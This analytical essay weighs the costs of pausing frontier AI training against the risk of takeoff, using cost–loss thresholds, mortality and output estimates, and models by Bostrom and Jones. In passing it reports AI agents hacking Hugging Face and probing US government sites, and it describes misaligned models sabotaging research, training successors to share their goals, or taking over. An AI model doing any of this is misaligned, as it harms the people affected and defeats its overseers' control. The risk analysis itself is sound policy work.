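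A laboratory that pauses for a year might not stay a full year behind. In Gan's equations, if it pauses at the start of takeoff and then returns to its usual research share, it finishes only about five months late, because compute keeps growing during the pause. Catching up that quickly could create other dangers.

Gan's scenario also assumes that takeoff happens. A false alarm would usually delay smaller improvements, although it could also delay a takeoff that was going to begin a year or two later, along with its benefits and dangers. The simple cost–loss table uses the same C whether or not takeoff happens, but using different values has little effect on the threshold when L is large. If a pause costs 1 without takeoff and 3 with it, and L is 20, the regret of a false alarm is 1 and the regret of a miss is 17. The threshold is then 1/18, or 5.6 percent, compared with 5 percent if the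 cost were 1 in both cases.

To express service losses as shares of world output, we need to estimate what better models would add to it. Present revenue gives a rough starting point. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion for OpenAI and more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. At that rate the two companies would earn about $73 billion a year, or roughly 0.06 percent of world output. Customers presumably value the services at more than they pay, and revenue was growing fast. By the end of July Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year.

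Revenue doesn't measure what future models would add, so the totals below assume gains of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of world output as low, middle and high cases. Under the delay rule, a one-year pause would cost that share of one year's world output, before accounting for discounting or catching up.

### OpenAI's own halts

OpenAI has twice halted some of its frontier training, which offers a little direct evidence about costs. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and it had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. After the two weeks, OpenAI kept its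 largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much the halt cost. Forlini quotes outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million, but those are for the compute OpenAI used to investigate the hack. The visible delay was short. 刘 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said new models were still due soon and the halt would affect later ones. 杨 reports in *AI面临失控？* that OpenAI had given Astra a limited release by early September.

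A one-year pause would probably cost more than 26 times as much as this two-week halt, even for OpenAI alone. The halt covered only some training, and the first weeks of a halt are probably the least expensive, because a company can spend them on repairs it needed anyway and can still release models that are nearly finished. After several months it would have nothing new to release.

The new safeguards use extra compute for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used to run the monitored models. This overhead doesn't apply to all research compute. If it did, and research speed rose with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, research would be about 9 percent slower, a delay of about one month in every year. But that delay would come from the safeguards, which OpenAI could have adopted without a pause.

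### Idle chips and shareholder losses

A laboratory that stops frontier training can use its chips to serve customers instead. In Gan's model, moving all compute to customers would raise the monthly value of services by about 49 percent. The compute serving them would more than double, but extra compute has diminishing returns. If the chips stood idle, society would lose the work they could have done before they went out of date. Their purchase price isn't an additional cost, because their owner has paid it either way. Adding the value of idle chips to the value of the models they would have trained would count the same loss twice.

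The freed compute could also go to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Only the second option delays new capabilities, but customers lose less under it if those capabilities would improve their services only modestly. That is more likely in a false alarm than in a real takeoff, so a mistaken pause could free compute for safety work with little loss to customers.

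A pause might cost even less if customers have not caught up with the models they already have. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that slowing frontier development would help laboratories strategically by giving them time to reduce the overhangs that advancing models have created. If those overhangs include abilities that businesses haven't yet learned to use, some of the gains from AI would continue during a pause. But if laboratories would benefit from a slowdown, they also have a commercial reason to understate its cost.

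A fall in a laboratory's share price is a poor measure of C. Suppose a pause reduces the laboratory's future profits by $10 billion. If competitors earn $6 billion of that by serving its customers instead, society loses at most the other $4 billion in profit, plus any value customers would have received from better models beyond the price. Adding the fall in share price to the full value of the delayed services would count some losses twice, since part of the fall reflects those same services.

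OpenAI's operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion implies spending of about $19 billion in one quarter. A pause would save society only the part of this spending that goes to people, electricity or equipment that could be put to other work.

### Delayed medicine

The greatest potential harm from a mistaken pause is loss of life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. He argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so more people would die before the cures arrive if it were delayed.

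Attributing all 62 million deaths to a one-year pause assumes that the pause would delay these cures by a full year and that the cures would eventually prevent every death. Even in his successful case, Bostrom assumes that death rates fall only to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would still mean about 6 million deaths a year among today's population. A one-year delay could then cause closer to 56 million deaths.

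The pause might also delay the cures by much less than a year. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of human-level general intelligence would be unlikely to reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach patients around the world. A slow rollout doesn't by itself make delay less harmful, since starting it a year later still loses a year of its eventual benefit. But if existing models can already propose promising drugs faster than clinics can test them, a year without better models need not postpone treatments by a year.

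In a false alarm, the delayed models usually would not be superintelligent. By the same arithmetic, a two-week worldwide halt would cause 2.4 million deaths, a figure few people would accept for two weeks of ordinary progress. The 62 million should be treated as an upper estimate and multiplied by the fraction of deaths that the delayed progress would eventually have prevented. A one-year delay would then cause 6.2 million deaths if that fraction is 10 percent and 620,000 if it is 1 percent, which is still a very large number for an unnecessary precaution.

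This upper estimate counts only deaths. Non-fatal illness would add to the harm, as would any other disaster that better AI would have prevented. Scientific delays are mostly recoverable, since a theorem proved a year late is just as useful from then on.

### Ground lost to rivals

If a pause only shifts profit to a rival, the lost ground is a transfer between companies. During OpenAI's August halt, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Customers could have switched to Anthropic with little loss to society, even if the switch was expensive for OpenAI. A pause does real harm if it lets a rival that is less careful, or more willing to misuse AI, reach dangerous capabilities first.

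Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wants to prevent authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, and also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

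According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. On those estimates, a one-year pause by the leader alone would use up its whole lead. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American advantage is mainly in AI compute, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. He argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall, because compute increasingly translates into research speed as AI does more of the research.

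If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a ninefold American advantage in compute makes research three times as fast. Parrack considers that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If three companies split the American compute equally, each would have three times as much as a pooled Chinese project but would work only about 1.7 times as fast. They could still rebuild a lead, though more slowly. Parrack's argument is also about pacing, and a complete halt gives up more speed than pacing does while it lasts.

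Even a small increase in danger could outweigh the other harms of a mistaken pause. If losing the lead raised the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be about 8.3 million lives. That is more than the number of lives lost to delayed medical progress if that progress would have prevented 10 percent of deaths. A pause that rivals also observed would avoid most of this danger, but somebody would have to enforce it.

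### Enforcement

Inspectors would need to check that developers used no compute to train or improve frontier models. Gan thinks large amounts of compute are detectable and that inspectors can tell training from serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, so a pause that allowed safety research would need more intrusive inspection than one that used all compute to serve customers. It would also make better use of the time.

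An inspection agency with a budget of $1 billion a year would cost less than 0.001 percent of world output. The larger losses from enforcement would come from rules that also restricted harmless work, such as a university's climate model or a company's small medical model. These losses would grow if the rules covered smaller amounts of compute to catch more efficient training methods.

### The total in lives and output

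The table combines the assumptions for a one-year pause. The low, middle and high rows assume that the delayed progress would eventually have prevented 1, 10 and 100 percent of deaths and added 0.1, 1 and 10 percent to world output. The last column converts each life into 100 years of average output per person, an illustrative rate.

| Estimate of C | Lives lost | Share of people alive | Output lost, as a share of one year | Lives and output together, as a share of one year's output |
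|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 620,000 | 0.0075% | 0.1% | 0.85% |
| Middle | 6.2 million | 0.075% | 1% | 8.5% |
| High | 62 million | 0.75% | 10% | 85% |

Lost lives make up most of the total in every row, so the estimate depends more on AI's medical benefits than on lost sales of AI services. Reversing this would take a much lower value per life or a much lower estimate of those benefits. The rows exclude any lead lost to rivals, which depends on who joins the pause.

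For an ordinary false alarm, the low and middle rows are more plausible than the high row, which is based on the assumption that a year of frontier progress brings the end of all death a year closer. Someone who thinks superintelligence is near, and that an unnecessary pause would delay it by the full year, could still defend a figure close to the one in the high row.

### Longer and permanent pauses

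The upper estimate of deaths rises in proportion to the length of the pause, but the loss of services can grow faster than that. The figures below come from applying Gan's equations to a pause in which customers keep their usual 45 percent of compute, then get most of the compute after it ends.

| Length of pause | Share of five-year services lost | Upper estimate of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | under 0.1% | 2.4 million |
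| 6 months | 1.3% | 31 million |
| 1 year | 3.6% | 62 million |
| 2 years | 12% | 124 million |
| 3 years | 28% | 186 million |

Lengthening the pause from one year to three raises the service loss about eightfold. In Gan's scenario, growth in compute alone doubles the value of services each year, so each additional year of delay holds back more. The cost of a one-year pause is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a longer one. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown would be needed to make the risk from AI very small.

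Withdrawing existing models as well would take away the value people already get from them and interrupt work that depends on them. Gan's model leaves out the interruption, so the real difference is probably larger than the modeled gap between 3.6 and 4.7 percent of five-year services.

A pause meant to be temporary might also never end. The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people who oppose big changes have typically blocked them indefinitely, and he gives nuclear energy as the classic example. One reader objected that many countries still run nuclear reactors, and Hanson replied that nuclear energy's potential was vastly larger. Another reader pointed out that when only some regions block a technology, people can see from the others what it could have done. A worldwide pause would leave no such region, so people might not notice how much they were losing.

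Even a small chance that a pause lasts far longer than planned can dominate C. If a one-year pause has a 5 percent chance of lasting 21 years, the expected delay is two years, and the upper estimate of deaths doubles to 124 million. In Gan's scenario, customers would lose about 67 percent of the five-year value of services if capabilities stayed frozen and customers kept their usual share of compute. A 5 percent chance of such a freeze raises the expected loss for a one-year pause from 3.6 to 6.8 percent. These figures omit losses after the fifth year, which would make up most of the loss from a permanent freeze.

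How a pause ends therefore affects C as much as its planned length does. OpenAI halted training again in September, after its agents behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this time the company gave no end date and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. A company under commercial pressure has strong reasons to resume anyway. A government that adopted the same condition might not let training resume, because officials could always ask for one more safeguard.

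A pause that expires on a fixed date unless a fresh decision extends it would be less likely to become permanent by accident. This would reduce the harm from pausing on a false alarm. The expiry date would also risk ending a justified pause too early, but that matters only if takeoff has begun.

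## What would be lost by pausing too late

The expected loss L from an unhalted takeoff is the probability q of a catastrophe times the value V it would destroy. People arguing about AI risk sometimes use the value of the whole world as L, which makes the threshold for pausing a tenth of what it should be if q is 10 percent.

A takeoff could also go well, and how its benefits enter the calculation depends on whether a pause delays them or prevents them. Let W be the value of the future without takeoff and G the extra value of a takeoff that goes well, and assume that a catastrophe leaves nothing. An unhalted takeoff then has an expected value of (1 − q)(W + G). A permanent pause keeps W, so its advantage over an unhalted takeoff is

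qW − (1 − q)G.

A temporary pause that removes the danger keeps both W and G, minus the cost of the delay, D. Its advantage is

q(W + G) − D.

With W = 1,000, G = 300, D = 9 and q = 10 percent, the permanent pause is worse than the unhalted takeoff by 170, but the temporary pause is better by 121. The benefits of takeoff are a reason not to pause forever, but they can also favor a temporary pause, because a catastrophe would destroy them along with everything else.

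For a temporary pause, V is therefore W + G. The delay, D, is part of the cost of pausing when takeoff has begun, so subtracting it from L as well would count it twice.

### The probability of catastrophe

Few published estimates of catastrophe assume both that takeoff has begun and that nobody halts it. An estimate in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* comes close. In its scenario, AI takes 1.5 years to get from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed is 75 percent. The group gives this number "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. It worries mainly that a fast takeoff leaves little time to make each new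 model safe. A misaligned model doing AI research could also sabotage the work or train its successor to share its goals.

Some individual researchers give similar numbers. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of human extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neither estimate is conditional on takeoff.

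Larger groups of experts give much lower numbers. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June about the chance, by 2100, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance at 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt.

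The panel's 10 percent is probably lower than q. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything so deadly happened, whereas q applies only if nobody halts takeoff. The question also excluded any AI takeover that leaves most people alive. But the forecast runs to 2100 and includes catastrophes that a pause now might not prevent.

In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to one version of the question, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among 1,321 respondents, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Because L is proportional to q, someone who trusts all the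 respondents equally should use the mean, which makes L about three times as large as the median does.

Estimates also depend heavily on who gives them. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, people who had chosen to attend gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent on a similar question.

The widest gap is between sceptics and people who are already worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent and the concerned experts put it at 20 percent, about 167 times as high. Part of the gap may come from disagreement about whether takeoff will happen at all. If both groups saw takeoff as the only route to catastrophe, sceptics who gave it a 5 percent chance would have a q of 2.4 percent, and concerned experts who gave it a 50 percent chance would have a q of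 40 percent, about 17 times as high.

The calculations below use values of 2, 10 and 75 percent for q. A value between 10 and 20 percent best fits the broad surveys, since most respondents could assume somebody would intervene. Defending 75 percent requires believing that alignment is hard and that a fast takeoff would leave too little time to solve it.

### Damage short of extinction

A full estimate of L adds up the losses from every bad outcome, weighted by probability, including outcomes that most people would survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts also forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 will be $70 billion if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow.

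These sums are small compared with the cost of a pause. Damage of $100 billion is about 0.08 percent of one year's world output, so it would take about ten such disasters to equal even the low estimate of C for a one-year pause. If a pause left existing models in use, criminals could still misuse them.

Political damage could be far larger. The median expert thinks that if AI progresses rapidly, there is a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Countries have recovered from authoritarian rule, but a government with AI surveillance and AI-run security forces might be much harder to remove. Suppose an unhalted takeoff has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction and a 10 percent chance of causing permanent tyranny, and that tyranny would destroy 30 percent of what extinction would. Extinction then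 adds 5 percent of V to L, and tyranny adds another 3 percent.

### What people pay to avoid dying

Economists infer the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American government agencies use about $10 million per life when they assess safety rules.

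*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year of output per person (about $85,000). The full $10 million equals about 118 years of output per person, close to the 100 years per life used above to estimate C. At 100 years per life, V for everyone now alive is 100 years of world output, so with a q of 10 percent, L is ten years of world output.

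This method works less well for large risks, because someone with an average income couldn't pay $7.5 million to avoid a 75 percent chance of death. Jones's model accounts for this by making each additional dollar harder to give up as spending rises. In his baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 2 percent, the best share rises to only 23.2 percent.

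Jones chose these inputs as illustrations, and nobody knows how well such spending would work. He therefore ran the model 10 million times with different values, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2 percent. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output a year. It was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations. Counting as many future people as are now alive raises the baseline share from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

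The middle estimate of C for a one-year pause was 8.5 percent of one year's output. Spending in Jones's baseline would be almost twice that every year for ten years, and would reduce risk by a third of a percentage point.

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), includes the benefits of AI and calculates how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The table gives the highest acceptable risk if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, if it immediately makes consumption infinite, and if it raises growth to 10 percent and also halves the death rate.

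| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, the amount a person can gain from consumption in a year has a ceiling. For someone with a γ of 2, infinite wealth is therefore only slightly better than very fast growth, and neither justifies much risk of extinction. Longer lives justify far more risk because the ceiling doesn't apply to the gain from extra years of life, and years of life are also what extinction takes away.

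Jones also considers an AI that adds 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction for every year it runs. With a γ of 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the best choice is never to turn it on. The model assumes the economy doesn't grow without this AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, which shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15 in the case most affected.

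The risks in the table are acceptable only if the alternative is never adopting AI. Jones notes that it may be better to delay until the risk is lower, and whether the alternative is never adopting AI or adopting it later matters even more when AI could greatly extend lives.

### Longer lives for people now alive

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people now alive, and measures what they would gain or lose in years of life. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 years left with it. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it gives people a longer expected life than never launching it when

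(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds whenever x is below about 97 percent, but that limit depends on assuming that people would live very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a person's life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent limit applies to a permanent ban, which would give up 1,360 years of extra life per person. A one-year pause would give up only about 34 years of expected life for the average person, because in Bostrom's timing model everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year before superintelligence arrives. If the pause removed the whole danger, it would lengthen expected lives whenever the risk q was above 2.4 percent. If it removed only part of the danger, a starting risk of 20 percent would have to fall by about 2 percentage points to make the year worthwhile. Under the same assumptions, launching can therefore be better than a permanent ban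 at a risk of 90 percent, and a one-year pause can be better than launching immediately at a risk of 3 percent.

Even a limit of 2.4 percent is probably too high, because Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 percent assumes that deaths are spread evenly over time. Most people die old, and only about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. Using that rate during the pause lowers the limit to about 0.7 percent.

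Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year. The best delay, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[x₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where x₀ is the risk if the launch is immediate and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. On the best date, the safety gained by waiting slightly longer just balances the extra deaths. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. It gives these delays:

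| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays usually come when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if it improves very slowly and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the delays in this basic model, as does valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth. The delays become shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

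In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, safety research moves fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. It is then often best to reach that point quickly and pause there for a few months to a few years.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

In the table above, launching immediately can be the best choice at a 50 percent risk of killing everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is appalled that some of Bostrom's cases favor an immediate launch even at 95 percent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that the model ignores people's concern for future generations, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.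 But consent is more relevant to who may make the decision than to the size of L.

Other critics point out that people now alive also want their children to flourish and humanity to continue, so even a calculation that counted only their interests should include these wishes. Some add that a misaligned AI, or a person in control of an aligned one, could inflict fates worse than death, which would make V larger than the value of the lives at stake. Others complain that Bostrom gives no probability that medicine will extend lives without superintelligence. But he thinks that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI.

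Bostrom replies that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out separately. He also argues that governments come closer to benefiting their current citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. His critics answer that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction.

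The critics are right that this distinction matters, because even a modest concern for the future can turn a short delay into a long one. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is eight months. But if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

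### Counting future generations

On an impersonal view, V also includes everyone who would live later if humanity survived. Bostrom defended a version of this view in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. The waste in the title is the loss of good lives that people could have lived if technology had developed sooner. Despite this loss, Bostrom concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

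A delay wastes only a small part of a very long future, whereas extinction ends all of it. If civilization could last a billion years, a one-year delay would waste a billionth of its future, and lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

Häggström quotes a stronger claim from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, that lowering the risk of extinction by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives. This implies a V of at least 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the number of people now alive.

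Caring about the distant future doesn't always favor caution, however. Jones models an AI that makes consumption infinite, with γ set to 2. Giving the future much more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all future generations would live longer too. Jones is again comparing adoption with never adopting AI, whereas a temporary pause could preserve nearly all of those longer lives.

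The table shows L for each way of measuring V.

| What V measures | V | L if q = 2% | L if q = 10% | L if q = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 8.3 billion lives | 170 million lives | 830 million lives | 6.2 billion lives |
| The same lives, at 100 years of output each | 100 years of world output | 2 years | 10 years | 75 years |
| Remaining life per person after a good takeoff | 1,400 years | 28 years | 140 years | 1,050 years |
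| Present and future lives | 10¹⁶ lives | 2 × 10¹⁴ lives | 10¹⁵ lives | 7.5 × 10¹⁵ lives |

### When V is almost unlimited

If V is 10¹⁶ lives and q is 10 percent, even the high estimate of C, 62 million lives, gives an action threshold of about 6 in 100 million. An unconfirmed rumor of takeoff could then justify a worldwide pause. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss outweigh any ordinary consideration. Häggström, who is very worried about AI, wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking Bostrom's 2013 claim literally as a guide to policy.

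This near-zero threshold leaves out the chance that the pause itself causes a catastrophe. Bostrom warns, among other things, that enforcement could lead to a totalitarian state. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous.

Let s be the probability that a pause causes a catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is the credence in takeoff, p, times q. If the pause would remove that danger completely and V is so large that nothing else matters, pausing is better when

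p > s/q.

V no longer appears in the rule, so increasing it doesn't change the threshold. If q is 10 percent, the threshold is 1 percent when s is 0.1 percent and 10 percent when s is 1 percent. If s is greater than q, no credence in takeoff is high enough to justify a pause. Someone who wants a threshold near zero must therefore argue that a pause is extremely safe.

The two dangers are both uncertain, but they can have very different probabilities, so they don't necessarily cancel out. A one-year pause that expires automatically is unlikely to create a permanent dictatorship, so s could be far below 10 percent. Such a low figure would be harder to defend for an indefinite ban with worldwide surveillance of computing.

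Another way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how bad any outcome can be. If no catastrophe can count as more than 10,000 times as bad as C, and q is 10 percent, the threshold can't fall below 0.1 percent. The ceiling in Jones's model is not enough for this, because it limits only what one person can gain from consumption in a year, and the total can still grow without limit as more people live for more years. Anyone who limits the total must accept that, close to the limit, billions of additional lives make almost no difference. They must also choose the limit, and a limit ten times higher allows a threshold ten times lower.

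If a decision maker ignored any probability of catastrophe below, say, one in a million, a developer could run a thousand separate risks, each just under that threshold, and all of them would be ignored. Together they would amount to an almost one in a thousand chance of catastrophe.

People who give great weight to future generations can also reply that the risks from AI are not tiny. A 5 percent credence in takeoff and a q of 10 percent give a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, far above the probabilities that make fanaticism troubling. They don't need an enormous V to take such a chance seriously. When Jones halved his baseline risk to 0.5 percent, the best policy was still to spend 8.3 percent of output a year, even though he didn't count future generations.

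## Pauses that protect only in part

The protected share, e, is the fraction of L that a given pause prevents. The threshold C/L is correct only if e is 1, but e would probably be lower for a real pause.

### The threshold for partial protection

If takeoff has begun, a pause costs C and still leaves an expected loss of (1 − e)L. If takeoff has not begun, it just costs C. The expected cost of pausing is therefore C + p(1 − e)L, and the expected cost of carrying on is pL. Pausing is better when

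p > C/(eL).

With C = 1 and L = 20, a fully protective pause has a threshold of 5 percent. The threshold rises to 10 percent if the pause prevents half the loss and 25 percent if it prevents a fifth. If the pause prevents less than C/L of the loss, here 5 percent, no credence justifies it, because it would cost more than it saved even if takeoff had certainly begun. This limit will rarely rule out a pause for people who think L is enormous. If L is ten years of world output and a one-year pause costs 8.5 percent of one year's output, the pause has to prevent only 0.85 percent of the loss to be worthwhile when takeoff is certain.

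A pause may cost more during a takeoff than in a false alarm. Let it cost C₀ if takeoff has not begun and C₁ if it has. The regret of a false alarm is then C₀ and the regret of a miss is eL − C₁, so the threshold becomes

p > C₀/(C₀ + eL − C₁).

With C₀ = 1, C₁ = 3 and L = 20, the threshold is 5.6 percent for full protection, 12.5 percent when e is 0.5 and 50 percent when e is 0.2. However low C₀ is, the pause can be worthwhile only if eL is greater than C₁.

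Someone who is unsure about e should use its average, because the expected saving is proportional to e. In the first example, if e is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the threshold is 10 percent. Averaging the thresholds for the two values of e, 50 percent and 5.6 percent, would give 28 percent, which is far too high.

### Weaker and stronger measures

Governments can also choose measures short of a pause. Suppose L is 20 and a government has the three options below. The costs and shares are invented.

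| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the measure above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | 0.1 | 10% | 5% | – |
| Pacing | 0.5 | 40% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Pause | 2 | 60% | 16.7% | 37.5% |

A government with a credence of 20 percent would be right to prefer a pause to doing nothing, since the expected costs are 3.6 and 4. But pacing has an expected cost of only 2.9. Moving from pacing to a pause costs another 1.5 and prevents another 20 percent of the loss, or 4 units, so it is worthwhile only above 1.5/4, or 37.5 percent. In general, a stronger measure is worth adding when

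p > extra cost / (extra share prevented × L).

An argument that a pause is better than doing nothing is therefore incomplete if pacing is also available. At some costs, however, pacing is never the best option. If pacing cost 1.8, moving to it from inspection would need a credence of 28 percent, but moving from pacing to a pause would need only 5 percent, so any government willing to pace should pause instead.

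### State hazard and step hazard

Estimating e requires a model of where the danger comes from. The takeoff model that Gan uses to calculate service losses also includes a hazard, the chance per month of irreversibly losing control of AI if that has not already happened. If the hazards over time add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so H = 1.386 gives a probability of 75 percent.

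State hazard comes from keeping the current model running. It accrues every month, because each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, which may behave in ways that nobody has foreseen. It depends on how far capability rises and not on how long the rise takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both hazards:

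hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × exp(−S).

The state hazard of the current model is h, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Each 0.69 added to S, the level of safety knowledge, halves the total hazard. A pause stops progress, which removes the step hazard. The state hazard continues but falls as safety knowledge grows.

Slowing down does not directly change the total step hazard, since the laboratory eventually takes the same steps, but it does add months of state hazard. In this model, a pause therefore lowers the risk mainly by giving safety researchers time to make the later steps less dangerous.

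### When a pause lowers the risk

Let m be the safety knowledge that a month of pausing adds, A the total hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of standing still. The added knowledge removes roughly a fraction m of everything ahead. If the laboratory then follows the path it would have taken anyway, only later, a pause lowers the risk when

m × A > w.

Nobody has measured m. Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. He treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff, and calculates that a month of safety research, with the usual 5 percent of the laboratory's compute, would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

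With that productivity, a one-month pause at the start of takeoff removes about 0.119 of future hazard and adds only 0.002 while the laboratory waits. The benefit shrinks as takeoff continues, because less danger remains ahead and the current model is more dangerous to keep running. After 15.9 months of takeoff, pausing at the usual level of safety research raises the risk.

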